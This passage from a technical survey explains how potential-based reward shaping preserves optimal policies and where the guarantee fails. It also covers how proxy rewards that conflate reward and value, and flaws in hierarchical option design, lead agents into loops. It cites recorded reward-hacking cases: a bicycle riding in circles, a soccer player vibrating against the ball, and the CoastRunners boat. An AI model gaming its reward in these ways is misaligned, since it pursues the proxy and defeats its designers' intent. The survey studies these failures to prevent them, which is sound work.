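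The same cancellation happens on any path. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

Σ γᵏ(γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy starting from s₀ therefore receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), whether it loops or not. Klassen's slides derive the equivalent result that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same.

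*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes this as a guarantee that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that individual steps in a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards. Every step does if, for example, both states of a two-step loop have a potential of −10 and γ = 0.99. Each step then earns 0.1, and looping forever earns a discounted total of 10. But an agent that finishes the task also earns 10 from the shaping, because it moves from a potential of −10 to zero. Positive rewards during a loop are therefore not enough to show that looping is the better policy. One has to compare the loop's total reward with what the agent would have earned by finishing.

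Potentials can also reward subgoals. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. One of their potentials was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. Going back to an old flag doesn't raise it again, because the state records which flags the agent already has. If the state lacks such a record, the potential can depend on the agent's history instead. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials of this kind.

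### Where the guarantee stops

When an episode ends, there may be no later step to cancel the last potential. The usual solution, which Grześ described in 2017, is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Suppose a designer gives holding the key a potential of 10 and forgets this rule for episodes that run out of time. An agent that starts next to the key, picks it up and holds it until a time limit of 50 steps keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 10, or about 6.1. Opening the door earns only about 0.9. The best policy is then to hold the key until time runs out, which is the kind of behaviour the shaping was meant to prevent.

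Some researchers break this rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the task pays only at the goal and terminal potentials are zero, every run that misses the goal gets the same return, however close it came. Its method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

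Ng and colleagues also showed that any extra reward based on transitions that isn't in potential form changes the best policy in some environment, so the potential form is necessary if the designer can assume nothing about the environment. But a bonus outside this form doesn't always cause a loop. In the key task with γ = 0.9, for example, finishing is still the best policy with a bonus of 0.08 per pick-up. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

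Discovered subgoals raise a further problem, since an agent may revise them during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change over time, provided that each step uses the current version on departure and the next version on arrival:

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Many agents store past transitions and learn from them again later, which makes it easy to mix old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma warns against recalculating a stored transition's arrival potential while keeping its old departure potential. Suppose the potential for holding the key rises from 1 to 2 during training. With this mistake, a stored pick-up gives a reward of 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, while a stored put-down still gives a penalty of only 1. The agent then learns from a loop that appears to gain about 0.99 per round. Recalculating both potentials raises the put-down penalty to 2, which removes the gain.

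According to Bahrpeyma, even with correct bookkeeping, if the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience, the guarantee covers an enlarged process that includes those quantities and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. Potentials derived from discovered subgoals will often depend on such estimates or experience.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved that, for a learner that keeps its action values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates. Both versions make the same updates and, under the usual exploration rules, behave identically. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and a bad guess can slow learning badly. It can presumably also send an agent round a loop until experience corrects its estimates. Wrong values, rather than reward,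 would cause such a loop.

Large neural networks depart further from the theory. Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every potential improved results in deep reinforcement learning, although in the idealised theory it should make no difference.

Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states raise a related difficulty. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts these bonuses into a potential form that cancels out by the end of the episode. This prevents them from changing which policy is best, but it can also remove much of their benefit. Bahrpeyma reports that on *Montezuma's Revenge*, earlier corrections of this type did no better than exploring without a bonus. The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) kept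 the benefit by adjusting the bonus at each step so that an action that is worse for the task never looks better overall. It identifies worse actions using the agent's own value estimates, so errors in those estimates could weaken the protection in practice.

### Paying for value instead of progress

The ideal potential Φ is the optimal value function. Klassen notes that this choice gives every state an optimal value of zero in the shaped task, which makes learning easy. But rewarding an agent with the value of its current state, instead of the change in value, can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an example with three states and two actions, move and stay.

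The agent spends most of its time in a common state. When it chooses to move from there, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, from which the agent must return to the common state. It can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The true reward r is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number M at the terminal goal.

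Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, a true average of about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the agent is trained on a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, that gives 5 at the instrumental goal and is correct everywhere else. Always moving earns a proxy average of 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay, which earns a true average of −1, the worst possible.

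A proxy reward of 5 looks small next to 100, but anything above 0.99 would have the same effect. The agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only about once every 102 steps. Marklund and colleagues call such a proxy a conflation of reward and value. Formally, a proxy r̂ conflates the two if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

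Here V* is the relative value of a state, the expected total of future rewards after subtracting the best possible average from each one. The constants c and k allow for rescaling and shifting the proxy, neither of which affects which policy is best. The degree of conflation, β, measures how far the proxy has moved from reward towards value. Measuring relative value from the common state gives:

| State | True reward | Relative value | Proxy reward |
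|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 5 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |

The instrumental goal has almost the same value as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. Mixing a little value into the reward therefore raises the instrumental goal's reward sharply. With these numbers, staying becomes the best policy once β passes about 0.02, and the proxy in the table has a β of about 0.06.

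Their Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β*, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1. The proof uses the conservative bounds ε < β*/3 and M > 9/β*². For β* = 0.06, they require M to exceed 2,500, but the example already fails at M = 100.

Theorem 2 shows how such a proxy can arise when researchers learn a reward from human choices. Suppose a person compares clips of two possible moves from the same state and tends to prefer the move with better prospects. A common learning method assumes that the person judges only the rewards within the clips, not what happens later. If the person picks a move towards the key 73% of the time because its value is higher by 1, the learned reward for that move will be higher by 1. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the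 states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state example. The best policy under that reward has a true average of −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 1.01, so the terminal goal doesn't need to be especially valuable. With longer clips, the learner infers a mixture of reward and value, which can still lead to the same failure. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an alternative that assumes people also consider what comes after the clip, and estimates the reward and value functions separately.

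Rewarding the change in value avoids the problem in theory. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Knox and colleagues on rewarding an agent with the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. By the shaping theorem, this preserves the optimal policies, because the advantage is the expected task reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the optimal value function. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. One possible reason is that the errors don't cancel round a loop, so the agent can collect a small positive error as a bonus each time it repeats the loop.

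Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The key task has both, since opening the door ends the episode and the agent can pick up the key any number of times for no task reward. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. If the therapist earns proxy reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and cured patients stop coming, the best policy may be to repeat the one-minute exercise and never move on to longer ones.

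Marklund and colleagues state in their 2026 conference version that Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They argue by analogy that the same thing happens in Atari games and elsewhere.

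Their paper also doesn't study discovered subgoals. Theorem 1 applies whatever the source of the proxy, so it would cover a pseudo-reward that had the required form and was included in the agent's overall return. But a subgoal can cause a loop without any conflation. The lamp in the key task has no value, so a bonus for flipping its switch doesn't reflect any. If the bonus is large enough and the agent can flip the switch repeatedly, looping is still the best policy.

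### Keeping the bonus away from the manager

In a hierarchy, this calculation applies separately to each level, using the reward that level maximises. Under the standard split, the manager maximises only task reward, so it earns nothing by repeatedly sending the worker back for the key, while sending the worker on to the door gives a return of about 0.90 with γ = 0.99. If the manager also receives a pseudo-reward of 1 per pick-up, looping becomes the better policy, with a return of about 50.3 for the two-step loop and about 1.9 for finishing.

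In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) arranges a task as a tree of subtasks, and each parent uses the values of its children to choose among them. Adding pseudo-rewards to these shared values would, in Dietterich's word, "contaminate" them, so his method learns two completion functions for each subtask, which estimate the reward still to come before the subtask ends. One includes the pseudo-reward, and the subtask uses it to choose its own actions. The other estimates only the task reward those same actions will earn, and parents use only this estimate. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) describes the same split.

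Dietterich's usual pseudo-rewards give some extra protection against looping. A MAXQ subtask typically receives 0 for ending in its goal and a negative pseudo-reward for ending anywhere else, so repeated success would add nothing to the parent's reward even if the pseudo-rewards were mistakenly included in it. A pseudo-reward of +1 for success would teach the worker much the same thing, but it is riskier because the parent could then accumulate reward by looping.

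Kulkarni and colleagues kept the two rewards apart by training separate networks. Rafati and Noelle did the same with discovered subgoals, so discovering subgoals does not by itself remove this safeguard.

Some hierarchical designs weaken the separation between subgoal rewards and the task return. If the manager in *S3* can choose an easy subgoal, undo it and choose it again, it can collect its internal reward for reachable subgoals repeatedly. Whether looping is then the best policy depends on the size of that reward relative to the task reward. An agent without levels has only one return, so any bonus for an intermediate step adds directly to what the agent maximises. This includes the process rewards that developers use to train some language models.

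An option that fails to stop at its subgoal causes a different problem. Even if the manager's values are correct, it never gets to use them. For a worker that can leave the subgoal and return in two steps, looping is now worth about 50.3, compared with 1 for a single visit. If the worker also learns its own termination rule from the pseudo-reward, it will learn not to stop.

A fixed time limit on each subgoal limits how much reward the worker can collect by looping. In *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the manager chooses a subgoal every c steps, and the worker earns an internal reward for completing it. In a design like this, if the worker can complete a subgoal more than once before the time runs out, a two-step loop could earn it that reward up to about c/2 times. The manager then chooses again, and because it maximises task reward,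 it gains nothing by choosing the same subgoal.

The form of the pseudo-reward can also discourage looping inside an option, as it does in Machado and Bowling's options. Their pseudo-reward is a change in potential without the γ that the shaping theorem requires, so moving up by d and back down still has a small positive value. But repeating this forever is worth only d/(1 + γ), about half of d when γ is close to 1, while moving up once and stopping is worth d.

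Keeping the pseudo-reward from the manager can't prevent looping if the task reward itself includes a reward for the subgoal. The manager is designed to maximise the task reward, so if the agent can earn points for the key repeatedly, the manager has the same incentive to loop as a non-hierarchical agent.

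## What goes wrong between the levels of a hierarchy?

Keeping pseudo-rewards out of the manager's return removes one reason to loop, but the levels can still work badly together. The worker maximises something narrower than the task, the manager relies on estimates that may be wrong, and both usually learn at the same time. These problems can waste steps, slow learning or, in some cases, keep an agent going back and forth indefinitely. Researchers have measured wasted steps and failed episodes far more often than loops.

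### A good exit for the worker, a bad one for the task

Suppose a worker earns its pseudo-reward for leaving a room as quickly as possible. One door is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. The other door is 5 steps away, and the goal is 4 steps beyond it. The worker maximises its pseudo-reward by taking the nearer door, so the agent needs 13 steps to reach the goal instead of 9. The manager can't correct this choice because its only relevant option is "leave the room".

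In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich calls a policy recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best policy the hierarchy allows. Here the 13-step route is recursively optimal and the 9-step route is hierarchically optimal.

The two can't differ in this way if every subtask has a single end state. A designer could therefore replace "leave the room" with one option per door, and the manager would learn to pick the farther door. Changing the pseudo-reward also works. If the worker loses 1 point per step, the pseudo-reward for the far door must be more than 2 points higher than for the near one for the worker to choose it. But the designer has to guess these values in advance, and a guess that suits one goal may be wrong when the goal moves.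 Dietterich notes that Dean and Lin found a way for the learning algorithm to revise these guesses.

A worker that ignores everything outside its subtask has less to learn. For example, a robot's best route to a door often doesn't depend on what the robot is carrying. Dietterich's method can also recover some of the performance lost to this narrow view after training, by choosing a subtask again at every step instead of finishing each one. That requires learned values in every state at every level, so it takes more exploration, computation and memory.

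In the two-door example, the agent wastes four steps but still reaches the goal. Dietterich's analysis doesn't settle whether recursive optimality could ever cause a permanent loop. For tasks that end, he assumes that every deterministic policy has some chance of reaching a terminal state from any state, which rules out permanent loops.

### Options that end at once or never end

The option-critic learns where its options should end from the task reward, so nobody has to guess the value of each exit. Its weakness lies in the update for the termination rule, which Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*, write as

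∂J/∂θ = E[−(∂β(s′, o)/∂θ) · A(s′, o)], where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

J is the expected return, and θ are the parameters of the termination rule β. As before, the advantage A is the value of continuing, Q, minus the value of letting the manager choose again, V. Stopping becomes more likely where A is negative and less likely where it is positive.

Suppose two options have values of 0.80 and 0.78 in some state. A greedy manager always picks the better one, so the state's value V is 0.80. The advantage A, which is the running option's value minus V, is then 0 for the better option and −0.02 for the other. A can never be positive, so no state pushes the probability of stopping down. Harb, Bacon and Precup argue in *Asynchronous Advantage Option-Critic with Deliberation Cost* that stopping only gives the agent more choices, since at worst it picks the same option again. Training therefore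 pushes the termination rule towards stopping after every step. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) add in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the value estimates makes this worse, because another option often looks better for a moment when it isn't.

A manager that samples options from learned probabilities can cause the opposite problem. If it picks each option half the time, V is 0.79, so A is +0.01 for the better option and −0.01 for the other. The better option then lasts longer and gets more practice. In *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, Kamat and Precup (2020) argue that the termination update suppresses the weaker option before the agent has explored it properly, until a single option handles the whole task.

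Both kinds of collapse leave an agent that is in effect flat, whether its options all last one step or one option never ends. Such an agent can still solve the task without looping, although it loses the benefits of hierarchy. In the Atari game *Asterix*, Harb and colleagues' agent without protection against collapse averaged 7,543 points, more than the two flat agents they list. The dangerous case would be an option that never ends and never reaches the goal, because the manager could not replace it.

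### Making options last

The most common remedy is a deliberation cost, a small penalty η each time an option ends. The termination update adds η to the advantage A, so an option can continue as long as its value is within η of the alternative. With η = 0.03, the option worth 0.78 in the example above has a corrected advantage of +0.01, and training makes it last longer. Longer options also spread the penalty over more steps. If γ = 0.99 and an option continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the penalty comes to about 0.11η per step, compared with η for a one-step option.

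Harb and colleagues compared nine versions of this cost on four Atari games, averaging five runs of each. Without the cost, the probability that the agent would end an option rose quickly to 100%. With it, the agent ended its options mostly at intersections in *Amidar*, where the player has to cover a grid while avoiding enemies. Every version improved the *Amidar* score, from 503 to between 742 and 830. In *Hero*, the best version scored 28,844, compared with 12,254 without a cost. But in *Asterix*, only one of the nine versions beat the agent without a cost. The same cost has less effect in a game with larger rewards, so a designer has to tune it for each environment.

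The timing of the cost also matters. When Harb, Bacon and Precup applied a high cost from the start, options grew to last the whole episode. They suspect that the random initial values favour one option by chance, and that the cost then keeps it running before the agent has learned the value of the others. They therefore raised the cost gradually over the first half of training. In *Asterix*, a final cost of 0.025 still lengthened the options early and slowed learning. With a final cost of 0.01, the options stayed short until about halfway through training, and the agent then did better than the other versions.

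Harutyunyan and colleagues found that a deliberation cost often replaced one collapse with the other. In Four Rooms, a standard grid of four connected rooms, the option-critic with this cost tended to learn options that stopped everywhere or nowhere. Their alternative, the termination critic, takes the termination rule away from the task reward entirely. It trains each option to end in a predictable place by minimising the entropy of its final state,

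H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. An option that ends at either of two doors with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, and one that always ends at the same door has an entropy of 0. The task reward still trains the option's actions. In a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved every 20 episodes, this agent learned faster than the option-critic with a deliberation cost, and its options ended in small, distinct regions.

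Any single end state satisfies the objective, whether or not it is useful, and in practice the method favours states that the agent visits often. The method also depends on every option being able to end eventually, because an option that never ends would satisfy the formula trivially. If such an option's policy went in circles, it could trap the agent in a persistent loop. Harutyunyan and colleagues didn't see any options that never ended, but they describe finding a general way to prevent them as an open problem.

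Kamat and Precup encourage diversity among options by adding a bonus for states where the options assign different probabilities to the same actions. They also train options to stop where this difference is larger than usual. When they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes in Four Rooms, their agent recovered faster than the option-critic, with a difference of almost 70 steps averaged over 300 runs. It also did better on several simulated robots. However, the agent maximises (1 − τ) times the task reward plus τ times the bonus, so with a large enough τ it could in principle do best by looping through states where its options differ.

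### Switching between two subgoals

A corridor has cells numbered 0 to 10, with a subgoal at each end. Reaching either end finishes the task and earns a reward of 1, so both subgoals are good ones. The manager has an option for going left and an option for going right, and γ is 0.99. Its estimates contain small errors in the two middle cells:

| | Cell 5, right | Cell 5, left | Cell 6, right | Cell 6, left |
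|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Estimate | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.965 |

No estimate is off by more than 0.015, but if the manager chooses again after every step, the agent goes right from cell 5 and left from cell 6 forever. Its return is 0, although finishing either option would have earned at least 0.95. No reward encourages this loop, and each choice looks correct according to the estimates.

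Now suppose the manager has to keep its choice for six steps or until the worker arrives. From cell 5, the agent goes right and reaches the end in five steps. From cell 6, it goes left and arrives in six steps, two more than necessary. The estimates are still wrong, but the agent no longer loops forever. Keeping each choice for two steps would also prevent the loop if the estimates in the other cells were correct, but keeping it for six guarantees arrival from either middle cell whatever those estimates are.

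Further learning would also break the loop because each round lowers the inflated estimates, as in the earlier example of the agent that kept putting the key down. Randomness would break it too. If the manager picks the other option one time in 20, the agent escapes after 20 steps on average. The loop can only last forever if the estimates are frozen and the choices are deterministic.

A fixed switching margin of 0.01 would have the same effect as commitment here, since going left from cell 6 looks better by only 0.005. A deliberation cost trains something similar into the termination rule. An adaptive cost may not help, however. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, set the cost of abandoning an option to

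max{0, Q(s, o) − maxₒ′ Q(s, o′)}

where o′ ranges over the other options. Abandoning an option is expensive when it is clearly the best and free when another is better. The agent has to learn this cost from a separate objective, because simply maximising return would drive the cost to zero. In the corridor, going right from cell 6 appears worse than going left, so abandoning it costs nothing and the agent turns round. Ammoura and colleagues themselves note that errors in the value estimates directly affect how long options persist.

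Their Four Rooms experiment gives some idea of how much harm frequent switching does in practice. They trained each method for 5,000 episodes in ten separate runs and then tested it:

| Method | Steps per episode | Options ended | Changes of option | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic, no cost | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost based on duration | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
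| Cost based on value gap | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The plain option-critic kept an option for only 1.5 steps on average, but it then picked the same option again more than half the time. The longest options gave the worst results, with a standard deviation of 36 steps between runs. All the methods finished every test episode, so in this environment neither switching options often nor keeping them too long caused a persistent loop.

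The second test was Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. After 250 episodes, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal. Over the next ten episodes, the agent with the value-gap cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for a duration-based one, again with large differences between runs. With a matching discount factor, every run of all three methods eventually recovered. Two of ten fixed-cost runs with a lower discount factor did not recover within 250 episodes. That setting already had the lowest success rate before the goal moved, and one can't tell from the reported success rates whether the ball was circling or stuck.

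### How long should an agent commit?

Klissarov and colleagues point out that the manager usually waits for an option to end before choosing another, so the agent can't change course even if new circumstances have made the option a poor choice. The best length for an option depends on the resources each decision uses and how quickly errors build up.

Suppose each decision costs 0.02, and each step adds an expected loss of 0.0004 for every step since the last decision. With a commitment of k steps, the average loss per step is

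0.02/k + 0.0004(k − 1)/2

Choosing again after every step gives an average loss of 0.02. Committing for 10 steps gives the lowest loss, 0.0038, and at 50 steps the loss rises to about 0.0102. Real errors may not grow this evenly, but committing for too few or too many steps still increases the loss.

*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (2026) formalises the cost of committing to an option as a "commitment loss" for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the environment. The error can arise because the agent learns its model from limited data, and small errors compound while an option runs. It can also arise because an outside input keeps changing during the option, but the agent sees it only when the option ends. For both cases, the paper derives the best probability of stopping from the deliberation cost and the scale of the error. This gives a principled basis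 for a cost that many algorithms treat as a rule of thumb. The analysis concerns the quality of plans and doesn't show that a bad choice of option length causes loops.

In *When to Re-Commit*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off for agents that reason over images and text. Such an agent can carry out several actions before it looks at the environment again, which reduces replanning but lets execution errors accumulate. They note that most current systems for long tasks fix this number of actions in advance.

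### Subgoals that the worker can't reach

The outcome of the option to fetch the key depends on how well the worker carries it out. Early in training, the manager may choose this option and the worker may end up against a wall. The agent then records that the option leads to the wall. This record is accurate at the time, but it becomes misleading once the worker has learned to reach the key. Many agents train repeatedly on old records, so the manager learns from a mixture of what the worker can do now and what it used to do.

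A common remedy is to change the record afterwards. Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), from Levy and colleagues in 2017, replaces the subgoal the manager requested with the state the worker reached. In the example, the record now lists the wall as both the subgoal and the state reached, which stays true however good the worker becomes. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, prove that this makes the manager's records consistent over time, provided that a subgoal specifies the whole state.

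The proof fails when the environment changes on its own. Consider a ship that has to pass a drawbridge at the moment it opens, 40 steps into the episode. Early in training, the worker takes 25 steps to reach the first subgoal and 15 more to reach the bridge, so the ship arrives on time. Later the worker learns to cover the same distances in 15 and 10 steps, so the ship arrives 15 steps too early and the manager's choice of subgoals no longer works. Relabelling doesn't solve this, because the subgoals haven't changed.

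In HiTS, a method from Gürtler and colleagues, the manager specifies a time as well as a subgoal. The worker stays in control for exactly that long and receives a pseudo-reward only if it is close to the subgoal when the time runs out. In the example, the manager can keep setting the first subgoal for step 25 however fast the worker becomes. Gürtler and colleagues prove that this removes the remaining inconsistency as long as the agent doesn't influence the moving part of the environment. If the agent influences it only occasionally, as when a racket hits a ball, the manager can learn to line up its subgoals with those moments. The manager also receives a small penalty for each new subgoal, which acts like a deliberation cost.

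Relabelling makes every recorded subgoal look reachable, so the manager never learns that a request is impossible. HAC therefore leaves some records unchanged and penalises the manager if the worker fails. If the penalty is too large, the manager learns to prefer easy subgoals. Suppose the worker reaches an ambitious subgoal 20% of the time, which gives a task reward of 1, and the manager otherwise receives a penalty p. That subgoal is worth 0.2 − 0.8p on average, while a subgoal right next to the agent is worth 0, so the easy subgoal has the higher value if p is above 0.25. If the worker succeeds only 5% of the time, as it might early in training, this threshold falls to about 0.05.

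Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a frequent cause of failure in which the manager optimises for reachability and picks easy subgoals that bring no progress on the task. Of all the failures between levels, this comes closest to a persistent loop, since a manager could keep sending the worker back and forth between two easy subgoals. This would be a rewarded loop, because the reachability penalty is part of what the manager maximises. But Bortkiewicz and colleagues measured success rates and distances to subgoals, not repeated states, so they haven't shown that agents behave this way.

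Their experiments concern a related choice, the distance at which a subgoal counts as reached. If this tolerance is too small, a beginner never succeeds and has nothing to learn from. If it is too large, the worker learns to reach subgoals carelessly. They multiplied the original tolerance by factors from 0.25 to 4 and recorded the percentage of successful episodes late in training, averaged over five runs:

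| Task and method | ×0.25 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge, HAC | 97.5 | 60.1 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Drawbridge, HiTS | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Moving platforms, HAC | 37.0 | 27.6 | 43.5 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Moving platforms, HiTS | 66.8 | 75.8 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 14.3 |
| Pendulum, HAC | 47.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 77.1 | 64.9 |

Timed subgoals can't account for the whole difference between HiTS and HAC on the drawbridge task. At the original tolerance, HiTS appears to solve the task while HAC fails, but HAC with a quarter of that tolerance succeeds almost as often as HiTS. Loose tolerances hurt performance most in the two tasks with moving obstacles, probably because those tasks require more precise positioning. The results for the pendulum and for HiTS on the moving platforms suggest that a very tight tolerance can also hurt performance, although the differences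 between runs were large.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues' remedy is to set the tolerance from the worker's recent performance. For each coordinate of the subgoal, the method picks a tolerance that a chosen fraction of the last 1,000 attempts would have met. With a fraction of one tenth, HAC succeeded in 89% to 99% of drawbridge episodes whatever the starting tolerance, but with one half it never exceeded 20%. The fraction therefore has to be tuned in place of the tolerance, and its best value differed between tasks.

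A success rate of 0.1% is a persistent failure, much worse than a detour, but it isn't evidence of a loop. In the drawbridge task, the agent can't actively slow the ship, and a ship that arrives at the wrong time hits the bridge and loses its momentum. In other environments, an agent might chase an unreachable subgoal until its time runs out, then receive the same subgoal and try again. The experiments on tolerance and timing don't show how often this happens.

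### When options slow learning down

An option can also be reachable and still make the task harder. Suppose a designer adds an option to the key task's seven actions that takes the agent back to the starting cell. An agent that explores by choosing among the eight at random gets through 30 decisions without picking this option only (7/8)³⁰ of the time, or about once in 55 attempts. As with the lamp, the manager cannot learn that going back has a lower value until the agent has opened the door at least once. Until then, the agent keeps returning to the start in an unrewarded loop.

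Options can do lasting harm when they are the agent's only actions, because further training can't recover a policy that the hierarchy leaves out. If the agent also keeps its ordinary actions, a good policy is still available, and the remaining concern is how long the agent takes to find it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues found contrary evidence when they gave a planner in Four Rooms sets of four options in addition to the ordinary actions. The planner had a model of the environment and used ten rounds of value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the states the agent can reach next. Averaged over all goal locations, even options with random policies and random stopping rules led to better plans than ordinary actions alone. Options with predictable end states generally did better still, while those from the option-critic with a deliberation cost helped only a little.

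These results are compatible with the harm in the key example, because planning and exploration use options differently. A planner can discard a useless option without leaving its current state, whereas an exploring agent has to go where the option leads and then spend more steps getting back. The harm is greatest when reward is sparse and the option is long. In *Asterix*, the higher deliberation cost lengthened options early in training, which slowed learning. The scores and termination rates that Harb, Bacon and Precup report show no sign of a persistent loop.

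## What loops have been seen in games and robots?

Several well-known loops come from flat agents, which have no manager or worker. In most of these cases, a person chose the intermediate step that earned reward, so they are weak evidence about discovered subgoals. They do show that agents learn rewarded loops in practice, and some are described in enough detail to work out why looping increased the agent's reward.

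### Rewards that people wrote

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021).

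Suppose the reward was one point for each metre the bicycle moved closer to the goal, the goal was 1,000 metres away and the circles had a radius of 30 metres. On each lap of about 188 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, so it collects 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. The circling bicycle passes that total in its 17th lap, after about 3.1 kilometres, and keeps earning. A penalty of one point per metre lost would bring each lap's total to zero.

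With discounting, the agent would have earned more from such a reward by riding most of the way first and then looping near the goal, because riding straight earns about three times as many points per metre as circling. It had apparently settled on a loop near the start that was easy to ride. Course slides from Brown University (2024) suggest that an agent may keep circling if turning towards the goal is risky, presumably because a bicycle might fall. The slides attribute the loop to an added reward for balancing, but Randløv and Alstrøm attribute it to the reward for approaching the goal.

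Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the task with one neural network for balance and another for steering. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell traced several known bugs of this kind to extra rewards that weren't potential-based.

Ng and colleagues also described a soccer-playing robot by David Andre and Astro Teller. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded the player for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could. If each touch takes two steps, as in the earlier doorway example, a goal would have to be worth roughly 50 touches before shooting became the better choice. Ng and colleagues don't report how often the player did this or how many goals were lost as a result. Andre and Teller's team competed in a simulated league, so the "robot" was probably a simulated player.

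OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

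DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The designers did intend the points as shaping, but in OpenAI's account the agent had no separate reward for finishing, so the score was the task reward. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, but if the designers had only put the target points into potential form, there would have been no task reward left. Every policy would then have earned the same return, and the agent would have had no reason to race unless the designers also added a reward for finishing.

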